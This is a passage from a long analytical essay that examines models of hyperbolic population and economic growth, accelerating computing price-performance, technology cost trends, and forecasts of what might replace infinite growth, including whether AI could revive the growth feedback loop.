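$$Y=Ap^{\alpha},\qquad y=Ap^{\alpha-1}.$$

Each extra person lowers y, because more people have to share the same land. Population grows until income falls to the level ȳ at which births only just replace deaths. Solving for p gives

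$$p=\left(\frac{A}{\bar y}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If α is 2/3, for example, doubling the level of technology lets the land support eight times as many people.

The growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of potential inventors, so it equals gp, where g is research productivity per person. By the formula for p, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology in percentage terms. Therefore

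$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p^2.$$

This is the hyperbolic law, so the model supplies an economic reason for the 1960 doomsday equation.

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. The annual growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people, and the fitted line put growth close to zero at zero population, as the model requires. In a more flexible version, the growth rate rose with population raised to a power, and any power above zero would produce a singularity. The estimated power was between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on the years included and the weight given to each period.

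### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's second test compares separate regions instead of fitting a curve over time. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If population drives invention, the larger regions, which started with more people, should have advanced faster.

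By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars, followed by Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania lacked even boomerangs and bone needles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that the four inhabited regions had a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order at random, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

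He also used the model to calculate population densities, after choosing a research productivity that gives the right density for the Old World:

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The order is good evidence that size helps, though not necessarily through the number of inventors, since a larger landmass also has more plants and animals that people can domesticate. The model's densities are much less convincing. Its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimate, and the model needs a research productivity about six times as high as in Kremer's regression. With that value, the population of the Old World would have become infinite in the 1570s.

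### Why the loop broke

Kremer did not forecast a singularity. In the full version of his model, population takes time to respond to income, and the response reverses once income is high enough. At low incomes, extra income helps more children survive. At high incomes, it leads parents to have fewer children, for instance because their time is worth more or because they spend more on each child's education.

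Technology improves at an accelerating rate until population can no longer keep up. Income per person then rises, and beyond a certain level it lowers birth rates. After this change, known as the demographic transition, more wealth no longer leads to more people. If new ideas also get harder to find, the growth rate of technology ends up proportional to the growth rate of population. If population then stopped growing, the growth rate of technology would eventually fall to zero.

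The simple model therefore describes only the period before the transition. But some researchers thought total economic output might have kept growing hyperbolically after population stopped doing so.

### Two dates for an infinite economy

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, give the same singular date, 2052 ± 10, for population and economic output. The margin of error is small because their curve includes oscillations that get shorter as the singular date approaches. Without the oscillations, the curve gave 2078 for population and 2067 or 2068 for American share prices, and dates decades apart fit almost equally well. The extra constants improve the fit, but they make the date more certain only if the oscillations are real.

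The match between population and output is also weaker evidence than it seems. The output figures come from DeLong's *Estimating world GDP* (1998), which uses Kremer's population estimates and infers early incomes partly from population growth. Johansen and Sornette also fit the *logarithm* of output, so the two curves are of different kinds.

They interpret the date as the time of a change of regime and don't expect anything to become infinite. They think this change has already begun, because population growth peaked around 1970. This makes the forecast hard to test, because a slowdown would support it as much as further acceleration would.

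Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, allows for chance. In this model, the growth rate of world output y is roughly

$$sy^{B}+\delta+\text{random shocks},$$

where s and δ are constants. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, so one bad century can delay everything that follows. The economist David Roodman criticises Kremer's regression for not carrying shocks forward in this way. Fitted to output since 10,000 BC, the model gives B = 0.55 ± 0.05, so that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The median date for infinite output is 2047, and the probability that it never happens is about 10⁻⁶⁹.

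That tiny probability holds only if the equation is right, and the economy had already fallen well behind it. Without shocks, an explosion in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. Roodman notes that output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which means it grew less than 4% a year. At that rate, the same formula would put the explosion in the late 2060s. The model's forecast depends only on the current size of the economy, so two decades of slower growth count as random shocks that needn't continue.

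In a passage that Vox quotes, Roodman expects that if the patterns of history continue, another explosion "wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big." His model can also produce a collapse if growth uses up natural resources. He argues that the real puzzle is why growth in leading countries has been so steady for 200 years. He finds that standard models produce steady growth only if economists assume that some input, such as population, grows at a fixed rate regardless of output. Yet American population growth has fallen to about a quarter of its 1820s rate, while income per person has kept growing at about the same pace.

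### One hyperbola or several exponentials?

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson models the same history of world output as a few exponential processes, each of which eventually overtakes the slower one before it, rather than as a hyperbola. A sum of four exponentials missed the data by 1.8% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But the sum was bound to fit more closely, because it had eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has only two or three.

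Hanson prefers a version with three modes, in which the transition from hunting to farming is sharp and the one from farming to industry is gradual. Output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry, and industry becomes dominant only in 2020. This version has not forecast well so far. It implies that output grew about 2.7-fold from 2000 to 2019, but it only doubled.

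Ben Garfinkel, who studies the risks of AI, argued in 2020 that the ancient data are too poor to establish hyperbolic growth, and that separate agricultural and industrial revolutions could explain the record as well as one smooth acceleration. The data are certainly poor. Kremer's main source puts world population in 4000 BC at 7 million, while another series he tried puts it at 86.5 million. His regression gives almost the same slope for both, but this is weak evidence that the result is robust, because the slope hardly depends on ancient history, when all growth rates were close to zero.

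Later studies don't provide much independent evidence either. Most of Kremer's figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison also drew heavily on the atlas for the period before 1500. DeLong took his population figures from Kremer, and Hanson used DeLong's output series, as did Johansen and Sornette.

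Kremer's own table, taken at face value, supports the second objection too. These are the average growth rates it implies:

| Period | Population at start and end (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 5 to 170 | 0.07% |
| 1–1500 | 170 to 425 | 0.06% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 to 900 | 0.25% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 0.6% |
| 1900–1950 | 1,625 to 2,516 | 0.9% |
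| 1950–1990 | 2,516 to 5,333 | 1.9% |

Population grew 85-fold between 5000 BC and 1500, so if growth had been hyperbolic, its rate would also have risen 85-fold. But the average rate from 5000 BC to the year 1 was about the same as from the year 1 to 1500. Kremer reports that the rate doubled, from 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.073% between then and 1600, but the first average starts in 10,000 BC and includes five thousand years of almost no growth.

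After 1500, the hyperbola fits much better. From the 16th century to the 1960s, population grew about sevenfold and its growth rate rose about eightfold. A single industrial exponential can't reproduce an acceleration this long, so Hanson needs either a fourth term or a very gradual transition. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) reaches a similar result with 206 population figures. It finds two early exponential periods, a long standstill in Roman times, about 290 years of hyperbolic growth and a slowdown since the 1960s. However, the data were smoothed first, which makes any pattern look more regular.

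On balance, the record favours a few periods of exponential growth before 1500, but it doesn't show that all of history fits this pattern. Output also accelerated after 1700. Outside the Beltway's *A bullish view of AI that's not so bullish* quotes world growth of 0.5% a year from 1700 to 1820, 1.9% by the end of the 19th century and an average of 2.8% in the 20th. But growth was fastest in the decades after the Second World War and has since slowed, although the economy is now several times larger.

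Productivity may even be growing more slowly than exponentially. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that it has risen by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, and that these amounts became larger after some historical breaks. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, confirm that additive growth fits modern data better than exponential growth does.

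A series of exponentials can still produce a dramatic forecast. Each of Hanson's growth modes was more than a hundred times faster than the one before, and he calculated that the next could double output about every two weeks. Roodman points out that an endless series of such jumps would also reach infinity in finite time. But two past transitions are far too few to predict whether or when a third will happen.

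### Could AI restore the loop?

The old feedback loop broke because richer people stopped having more children. AI could restore it if an economy can use its extra output to build AI researchers, without needing more people. Alexander (2019) describes this in *1960* as turning money into researchers, and Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* examines the same feedback loop.

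The extreme case, in which machines do all work, is easy to derive. Let K be the number of machines and A the level of technology, with output equal to AK. People invest a share s of output in more machines, which also do all research. As in Bloom and colleagues' equation for research productivity, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant:

$$\frac{dK}{dt}=sAK,\qquad \frac{dA}{dt}=cKA^{1-\beta}.$$

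Dividing the first equation by the second gives dK/dA = (s/c)A^β. After enough growth, K is therefore close to sA^(1+β)/(c(1 + β)), and the second equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\approx\frac{s}{1+\beta}A^2.$$

This is hyperbolic growth, however large β is. Harder ideas delay the singularity but don't prevent it, because the economy builds researchers quickly enough to compensate. Bloom and colleagues' published estimate of β for the US economy is 3.1 (their 2017 working paper had 3.4). With β = 3.1 and a stock of machines growing by 10% a year, the singularity would be about 41 years away.

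Growth needn't go nearly this far to be dramatic in real economies. Economists often define explosive growth as 30% a year, which doubles output every two to three years, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*. In a 2023 review of the case for explosive growth for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but didn't think high confidence was justified.

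### Bottlenecks

Much of the disagreement is about what happens if AI can do most tasks but not all. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work and AI reduces five of them to zero. Output per hour of human work doubles and then stops rising, however good the AI becomes. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) applies Kremer's "O-ring" theory to AI. The theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, is that the weakest essential part limits the whole process.

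Models' predictions can differ greatly depending on how they treat such parts. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. But that model assumes that plenty of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. If AI and human tasks had equal weight in such a model, a millionfold increase in AI's half would raise output a thousandfold instead of twofold. In a 2026 model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti that allows for bottlenecks, growth from additional AI workers trails off.

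In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti set their model's constants using data from about the last 40 years. AI could change those constants, for example by making it easier for scientists to combine earlier work. The objection to their treatment of research is reasonable, but faster research doesn't remove a bottleneck in building houses or caring for patients.

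*Eureka all day long* quotes the economist William Nordhaus, who imagined that an economy without such limits would be "information produced by information capital, which is produced by information". In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus argued that whether this could happen depends on how easily information can replace other inputs. He looked for signs that it had started, including accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to capital, and concluded that a singularity wasn't near. His data predate today's AI systems, so they can't show what those systems will do. But his tests remain useful, because they would show a change in the economy even if people disagreed about how capable AI had become.

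Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, and that textbook models can turn it into explosive growth. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and think 4–5% more reasonable. Double-digit growth, they argue, would need all of the following:

- fast automation across the whole economy
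- continued high spending on whatever AI automates
- enough buyers and investment
- no destructive AI-driven cyber incidents
- automated research that makes technology itself grow explosively

Their requirement that all five hold may be too strict, since very fast progress in one could partly make up for a shortfall in another. They have also bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, but this is a weak test of their main claim because they would win even if growth reached 12%.

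Their second condition is close to an argument that the economist John Quiggin made two decades earlier. Writing as John Q (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, he asked how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper. If the elasticity of demand for computing is ε, then quantity is proportional to price to the power −ε, and

$$\text{spending}\propto(\text{price})^{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With ε = 1.2, halving the price of computing raises spending on it by 15%, so computing takes up a growing share of the economy and pulls overall growth towards its own rate. With ε = 0.8, spending falls by 13%. Computing then becomes almost free, and slower industries determine growth. Only a value very close to 1 keeps growth steady, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge.

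Quiggin (2026) reposted the review in October as *The Singularity has been postponed*, after seeing a discussion of Moll and Imas's article. The new subtitle puts superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power", which is hard to reconcile with AI's recent mathematical proofs. But the economic argument doesn't depend on that date, because even superhuman AI could leave much of the economy unchanged if people spend most of their money on other things.

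Change would also be gradual just past the knife-edge. With an elasticity of 1.2, computing's share of all spending would take about 40 years to rise from 5% to half, if its price halves every two years and spending on everything else stays constant. In late November, Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, considered it slightly more likely that AI would transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave others largely unaffected, though he said nobody can tell for sure. The elasticity could rise if AI learns to do the physical and personal work that people now pay others to do.

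## Do the costs of technology fall at an accelerating rate?

The cost of computing fell at an accelerating rate over the 20th century as a whole, but the acceleration seems to have stopped around 2000. Outside information technology, most costs fall slowly and at a fairly steady rate, and some don't fall at all. Kurzweil's law, by contrast, implies that the computing power a dollar buys should grow exponentially, that its doubling time should keep shrinking, and that other technologies should show the same pattern.

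### Computations per dollar

Kurzweil's 2001 chart of 49 machines, starting with those of the 1890 US census, curves upward even on a logarithmic scale. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for information technology, also describes a century of exponential growth that "seems to be accelerating".

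The chart in Kurzweil's 2024 book gives much less support to the idea of shrinking doubling times. Adjusted for inflation, a dollar bought about 0.0000007 computations per second in 1939 and 130 billion in 2023. According to Kurzweil, a dollar now buys 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. These figures imply that the doubling time averaged 18 months up to 2005 and 16 months since. By the formula he had fitted to the 20th century, the average should have dropped from 20 months to 12, and a dollar should now buy about 220,000 times as much computing power as in 2005.

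By the same formula, $1,000 would buy the capacity of one human brain in 2023. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil expected this by 2019. But *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) points out that his own data for 2023 fall short by two orders of magnitude (the factor is about 77). If the doubling time stays at 16 months, $1,000 will buy the capacity of one brain in the early 2030s, and that of all human brains together in the mid-2070s instead of the 2040s. Kurzweil's dates would change little even if his estimate of the brain's capacity were far off, but they depend on the doubling time continuing to shrink.

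### A jump in the 1940s

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, built a separate series covering 253 devices and methods, from hand calculation in 1850 to the computers of 2006. One unit of computing power roughly matches a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two such numbers in 80 seconds. He compared early machines by how fast they add, and later ones by how fast they run standard test programs. The price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion over the period. The next table converts his growth rates into doubling times.

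| Period | Doubling time of computing power per dollar |
|---|---:|
| Before 1945 | No clear improvement |
| 1945–1955 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 38 months |
| 1985–1995 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months |

Kurzweil told the Computer History Museum that the progression had been smooth for 110 years, with no visible effect from either world war. But Nordhaus finds a sharp break in about 1944. Before the war, the best machines were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person working by hand, and the cost of a calculation had barely fallen. The early data are poor, but even large errors could hardly hide improvement as fast as that after the war.

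Much of the century's acceleration therefore came from a single jump, when electronics replaced mechanical parts. Doubling times then lengthened for three decades, shortened abruptly in the 1980s, and then lengthened slightly, whereas double exponential growth would have shortened them steadily. Differences of a few months mean little because they depend on the test used. For 1992 to 2002, a set of tests designed for personal computers gives a doubling time of 16 months, while Nordhaus's index gives 13.

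### Steady acceleration or a single break?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether plain exponential growth could explain long-term trends in the performance and cost of storing, transmitting and calculating with data. They used six measures, five of which go back to the 19th century. They counted only devices that set a new record, so gaps in the data on mediocre machines did not affect the results.

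They fitted a family of curves that includes exponential growth as well as slower and faster growth. The faster curves have the form of the doomsday equation, so their doubling time falls linearly and reaches zero at t*. Exponential growth should have produced a roughly constant doubling time, but doubling times shrank in all six series, by more than chance would explain. The test allowed for the tendency of neighbouring points to miss a curve in the same direction, which can make a trend look more certain than it is.

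So growth was faster than exponential over the whole period, but this doesn't make a singularity likely. The margins of error on t* were too wide for the dates to be useful. Nagy and colleagues also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of exponentials with a break between them, and compared the curves using a score that penalises each extra constant. The pair of exponentials scored better than the singular curve in five of the six series, while the double exponential scored worse than the singular curve in four. But the differences were too small to show which curve was right.

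Kurzweil's own figures since 2005 fit a past break followed by exponential growth better than they fit steady acceleration. Steady acceleration would have made doubling times much shorter after 2000, while exponential growth would have left them about the same.

### Has progress in chips slowed down?

Figures for AI chips point to a slowdown. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for graphics processors used in machine learning, and every 2.5 years for graphics processors in general. From 2019 to early 2025, the performance of the largest AI supercomputers rose about 2.5-fold a year, mostly because spending on their hardware rose 1.9-fold a year. Their performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, doubling every two and a half years.

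Kurzweil's 16 months is shorter partly because he plots only the best machine of each period. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), an extension of his chart by an investor at Future Ventures, does the same. Thousands of ordinary chips lie below its line, including everything Intel has made in the past 15 years. Plotting only the best machines is a fair way to follow the frontier, but the kind of calculation changes over time. The newest points are chips that do low-precision, 8-bit arithmetic, which is enough for many AI models but not for most scientific work. Kurzweil made a similar switch in 2001, when his projections from 2000 onwards assumed neural-network calculations, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones.

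Moore's law slowed much earlier. In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on the most cost-effective chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. The familiar figure of 18 months blends the two. Smaller transistors also bring fewer benefits than they used to. They once needed proportionally less voltage, so a chip could hold more of them and run faster without getting hotter. This effect, called Dennard scaling, has ended, as the Google engineer Norm Jouppi explained in a 2025 talk. Memory has become another limit. Epoch AI finds that the speed at which chips can move data in and out of memory doubles only about every four years, so faster processors spend more time idle.

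*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an essay in defence of Kurzweil, rejects doubling times of two to three years as a guide to the future because it says the longer trend continued "essentially unabated" from 1900 to 2023. But on a chart whose axis covers 21 powers of ten, even the 77-fold shortfall takes up less than a tenth of the axis. The better argument for optimism is that computing has recovered from a slowdown before. In Nordhaus's data, a decade with a doubling time of more than three years came just before the fastest decade.

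### Forecasting the past

To see whether other technologies follow the same pattern, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production figures for 62 of them, from beer to transistors. They tested forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means fitting a rule to the data available by some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Hindcasting can reveal when a curve with many constants fits the past closely only because it follows random fluctuations. One rule, which made cost depend on both time and production, fitted well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it.

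The best rule was Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft, under which each doubling of total production so far cuts the cost by the same percentage. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage a year, did almost as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that the gap between them is small. The reason is that production itself usually grows exponentially. If cost is proportional to e^(−mt) and total production to e^(gt), then

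$$\text{cost}\propto(\text{production})^{-m/g},$$

which is Wright's law. The two rules would give different forecasts if production stopped growing exponentially, but Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to compare them. This leaves the cause open. Under Wright's law, costs fall because people make more of something, so they would fall at an accelerating rate only if production grew faster than exponentially.

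Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust a forecast that assumes constant improvement. In their model, a cost falls by a fixed average percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock, and later shocks don't cancel earlier ones. If the forecaster estimates the average from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, then

$$\text{average squared error}\propto \tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}.$$

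The τ comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the other term comes from small errors in estimating the average, which matter more in longer forecasts. With m = 5, the sum is 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year forecast, so the typical error is about nine times as large. More than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies matched this pattern well, after an adjustment for shocks that partly carry over into the next year.

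These hindcasts also test for acceleration. If improvement had been speeding up, forecasts based on a constant rate would have predicted costs that were too high. Farmer and Lafond find no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly less than forecast, though few series are long enough to show it. The test could still have missed a gentle acceleration. The growth rate in Kurzweil's formula for computing rises by only about 28% in 20 years, which would turn an improvement of 10% a year into one of 12.8%.

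### Did Kurzweil pick the winners?

Besides computing, Kurzweil's 2001 essay discusses DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications, the growth of the Internet and miniaturisation. Critics can reasonably ask about the technologies he left out. Farmer and Lafond give a broader view because they started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly by whether data were available. The table converts some of their estimates into halving times.

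| Technology | Years of data | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---:|---:|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | 17 months |
| Solar modules | 34 | 7 years |
| Polystyrene | 26 | 12 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | 17 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 35 years |
| Crude oil | 23 | No clear fall |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | Cost rose |

Only five of the 66 technologies got cheaper by more than 12% a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. This list is close to Kurzweil's. Another 13 showed no statistically significant improvement. Coal, which Farmer and Lafond discuss separately, costs about the same after inflation as it did in 1890.

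The objection is therefore right about speed, since Kurzweil's examples are among the fastest-improving technologies on record, but it is weaker as an argument that exponential improvement is unusual. Bill Gates called such improvement rare and said that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model". Nagy and colleagues quote him and disagree, because many technologies improve exponentially, though much more slowly. A technology also does not need to be digital to improve exponentially. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes the book *The Second Machine Age*, which says batteries have improved slowly because they are chemical rather than digital devices. But more than half of Farmer and Lafond's list consists of chemicals and metals, and most of these got steadily cheaper.

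Kurzweil could reply that he makes his precise claims only about information technologies. This would make his choice of examples fair, but the law would no longer cover technology in general. The reply also needs a definition of "information technology" that doesn't depend on the rate of improvement. Otherwise, any technology that improves slowly could be left out as not yet informational, and the law could never be shown to be false.

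Farmer and Lafond's list has biases of its own. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, and people may be more likely to keep long cost records for products that are doing well. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) instead estimates rates of improvement from patents, so it can include technologies whose costs nobody has tracked, but it doesn't measure their improvement directly.

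## What would happen instead of infinite growth?

Hyperbolic growth has to end before the date of its singularity, because no physical quantity can become infinite. It can end decades earlier. The growth rate of world population, for example, peaked about 60 years before the date in the doomsday equation. What follows is much less certain. Modis expects an S-curve, Korotayev a lasting slowdown, and Panov and Nazaretyan a crisis. In a model of city growth, the acceleration can continue, but only if major innovations keep restarting it.

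### Modis's S-curve

In his 2012 chapter, Modis argues that every exponential trend in natural growth is the early part of a logistic curve. A rumour, for example, spreads slowly at first, when few people know it, and slowly again once most people have heard it.

To apply this to milestones, he needs a measure of how much each one changed the world. He assumes that the major milestones are equally important, and that importance is the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change from milestone i is then

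$$\Delta C_i=\frac{I}{\Delta T_i},$$

where I is the shared importance and ΔTᵢ is the gap before the next milestone. A gap of 50 years thus counts as twice as much change as a gap of 100 years. Modis plots these values against the milestones' numbers and fits a bell-shaped curve, the slope of a logistic. On its way up, the bell looks almost the same as the accelerating trend. After the peak, each milestone brings less change and the gaps lengthen.

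| Milestone after the Internet (1995) | Accelerating curve | S-curve, original fit | S-curve, 2025 fit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 2009 | 2033 | 2023 (AI, taken as observed) |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | 2050–2052 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 | 2085–2092 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 | 2142–2163 |

The accelerating curve has predicted poorly. It forecast five milestones by 2021, but in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) found that none had occurred. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) accepted AI as a milestone, dated it to 2023 and refitted the S-curve. He had suggested in an earlier update that the milestone the S-curve predicted for 2033 could be a cluster including AI, so its date for AI was ten years too late. The S-curve had predicted a gap of 38 years after the Internet milestone and the accelerating curve had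 predicted about 14, while the actual gap by his count was 28.

That makes the S-curve the better forecast so far, but Modis both made the forecast and chose the dates used to judge it. If he had dated AI to 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, the gap would have been 17 years, matching Korotayev's hyperbola.

The gaps also haven't started to lengthen. In Modis's latest list, the last five are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. The latest gaps are shrinking less steeply than the earlier ones, which is some evidence of an approaching peak. The predicted decline comes from the bell curve, which has to fall as fast as it rose. In 2012, Modis used this symmetry to conclude that the universe would end in roughly another 15 billion years.

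Modis also gives a physical reason for a peak. When cream mixes into coffee, the separate layers at the start and the uniform mixture at the end are easy to describe, but the swirls in between are not. Disorder, or entropy, rises throughout, while complexity rises and then falls. He defines complexity as the rate at which entropy grows, so an S-shaped rise in entropy produces a bell-shaped curve for complexity. The analogy is weak because it treats the cup as a closed system, whereas Earth gets energy from the Sun, which has let life build up complexity for about four billion years. Even if human complexity must peak one day, the analogy gives no reason to expect the peak now.

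### Can early data reveal the ceiling?

Kurzweil argues that growth continues through a chain of S-curves, as new technologies take over from old ones. Modis reports that Kurzweil expects the overall trend to level off only after the Singularity. Modis responds that a chain of small S-curves forms a larger one, which also levels off. He takes shorter and shorter lives of successive products as a sign that the top is near. In 2012, he applied this to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest, and its two successors seemed to last only a little over half as long, so he judged the technology to be 69–80% exhausted. But Windows 10 later went about six years without a successor, longer than XP had.

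The disagreement is really about the height of the larger ceiling, and early data contain very little information about it. Suppose that a logistic curve has reached a share p of its ceiling. The exponential on which it started is then higher than the curve by a fraction

$$\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An exponential exceeds the logistic curve it initially matches by 1% when the logistic has reached a hundredth of its ceiling, by 11% at a tenth, and by 15% at 13% of the ceiling, where Modis thinks most people would see the difference. With errors of about 15%, it is therefore hard to tell a ceiling eight times the present level from no ceiling at all. Milestone data have larger errors, since even Korotayev's fitted curve typically misses the length of the gap between milestones by about 20%.

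Modis's own population fits depend heavily on the period chosen. His curve for the data since 1950 is close to levelling off, with 9.0 billion people in 2040. His curve for the data from the time of Christ to 2000 has a ceiling of 1,750 billion. He gives that figure an uncertainty of up to 75%, but even the low end is over 400 billion.

He tries to narrow the possibilities by arguing that a growth process seriously affects society only after it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. Any process that already does so would then have at most about 14-fold growth left. This argument is close to circular, because nobody can know what share of its ceiling a process has reached without knowing the ceiling. He also expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for a while at 33% of the population, but it is now well over half.

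### Korotayev's inflection point

In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Korotayev interprets the singular date as an inflection point, using population growth as his model. He argues that the population curve found in 1960 correctly marked the end of an era, because hyperbolic growth gave way to a slowdown a few decades before the date at which the curve becomes infinite. He expects the same of evolution as a whole and thinks that slowdown has already begun.

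His evidence is that world population and world output stopped following their accelerating growth trends around 1973. He also cites studies of slowing technological and scientific growth, including Huebner's. He quotes David LePoire, who attributes the slowdown to costlier energy, limited natural resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the need to spend more on the environment.

The case is strong for population and fairly strong for output. It is weaker for evolution in general, since smaller families don't by themselves slow technology, and the decline Huebner found was only per person. If the turn came in 1973, the singular dates of 2027 and 2029 are only the latest dates by which some turn had to happen, as is true of any hyperbola.

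A slowdown wouldn't have to mean stagnation. LePoire notes that half of all discoveries still lie ahead at the inflection point of a logistic learning curve. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* considers continued growth at a calmer pace, with less stress from equipment going out of date and products being released without enough testing.

The slowdown might also be temporary. *About the Singularity in Biological and Social Evolution* (Malkov, 2020) describes hyperbolic growth as occurring while a revolutionary innovation opens up a new niche. Growth then slows, and the system develops gradually until another innovation restarts the cycle. The singular date marks the end of one transition, so it can't be used to predict when the next will begin.

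Korotayev now seems to expect a more dramatic change. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev (2025) put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one, and expect it to bring a "technological singularity" that fundamentally changes how humans evolve. Such a change could still happen while growth slows, but the forecast is hard to reconcile with Korotayev's earlier view that there was no reason to expect an unprecedented acceleration near those dates.

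### A crisis with an open outcome

Nazaretyan expects the curve to become vertical around the middle of the century, with a deeper change than either farming or the modern era brought. He and Panov see this as a crisis of evolution itself, in which the old form of growth can't continue and civilisation could collapse, settle into a more stable state or begin a new kind of development. Nazaretyan's wider theory is that societies survive more powerful technology only if their self-restraint grows with it.

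Panov's list of biospheric revolutions contains precedents. For example, cyanobacteria enriched the atmosphere with oxygen, which was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. Many of them died out and organisms that could live with oxygen took over, but evolution continued after the crisis.

Collapse, stability and a breakthrough would all fit this reading, so only an uneventful century would clearly count against it. Panov's singular date of 2004 passed without such a break, and he went on to study the slowdown in science and technology. Johansen and Sornette put a change of regime around 2052 but similarly leave open what would follow.

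### Cities that must keep innovating

A model of city growth offers a specific mechanism for collapse. Bettencourt, West and colleagues found in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007) that economic output and invention rise faster than a city's population. Among US cities, the number of new patents scales as population to the power 1.27, so a city with twice the population has about 2.4 times as many. Roads and petrol stations increase more slowly than population.

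Their growth equation is

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=\frac{Y_0}{E}N^\beta-\frac{R}{E}N.$$

N is the population, and Y₀N^β is the resources the city produces each year. R is the resources needed to maintain one person for a year, and E is the resources needed to add one. If β is below 1, as it is for animal metabolism, growth levels off. If β is above 1 and the city produces more than it needs for maintenance, the population becomes infinite in a finite time.

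Take β = 1.2 and E/R = 20 years, roughly the time a person needs to become productive. Maintenance then uses up 5% growth a year. A city with enough resources for 7% actually grows by 2%, and its singularity is

$$\frac{20}{0.2}\ln\frac{7}{7-5}\approx125\text{ years}$$

away. Growth at a constant 2% would make the city only about 12 times larger in that time.

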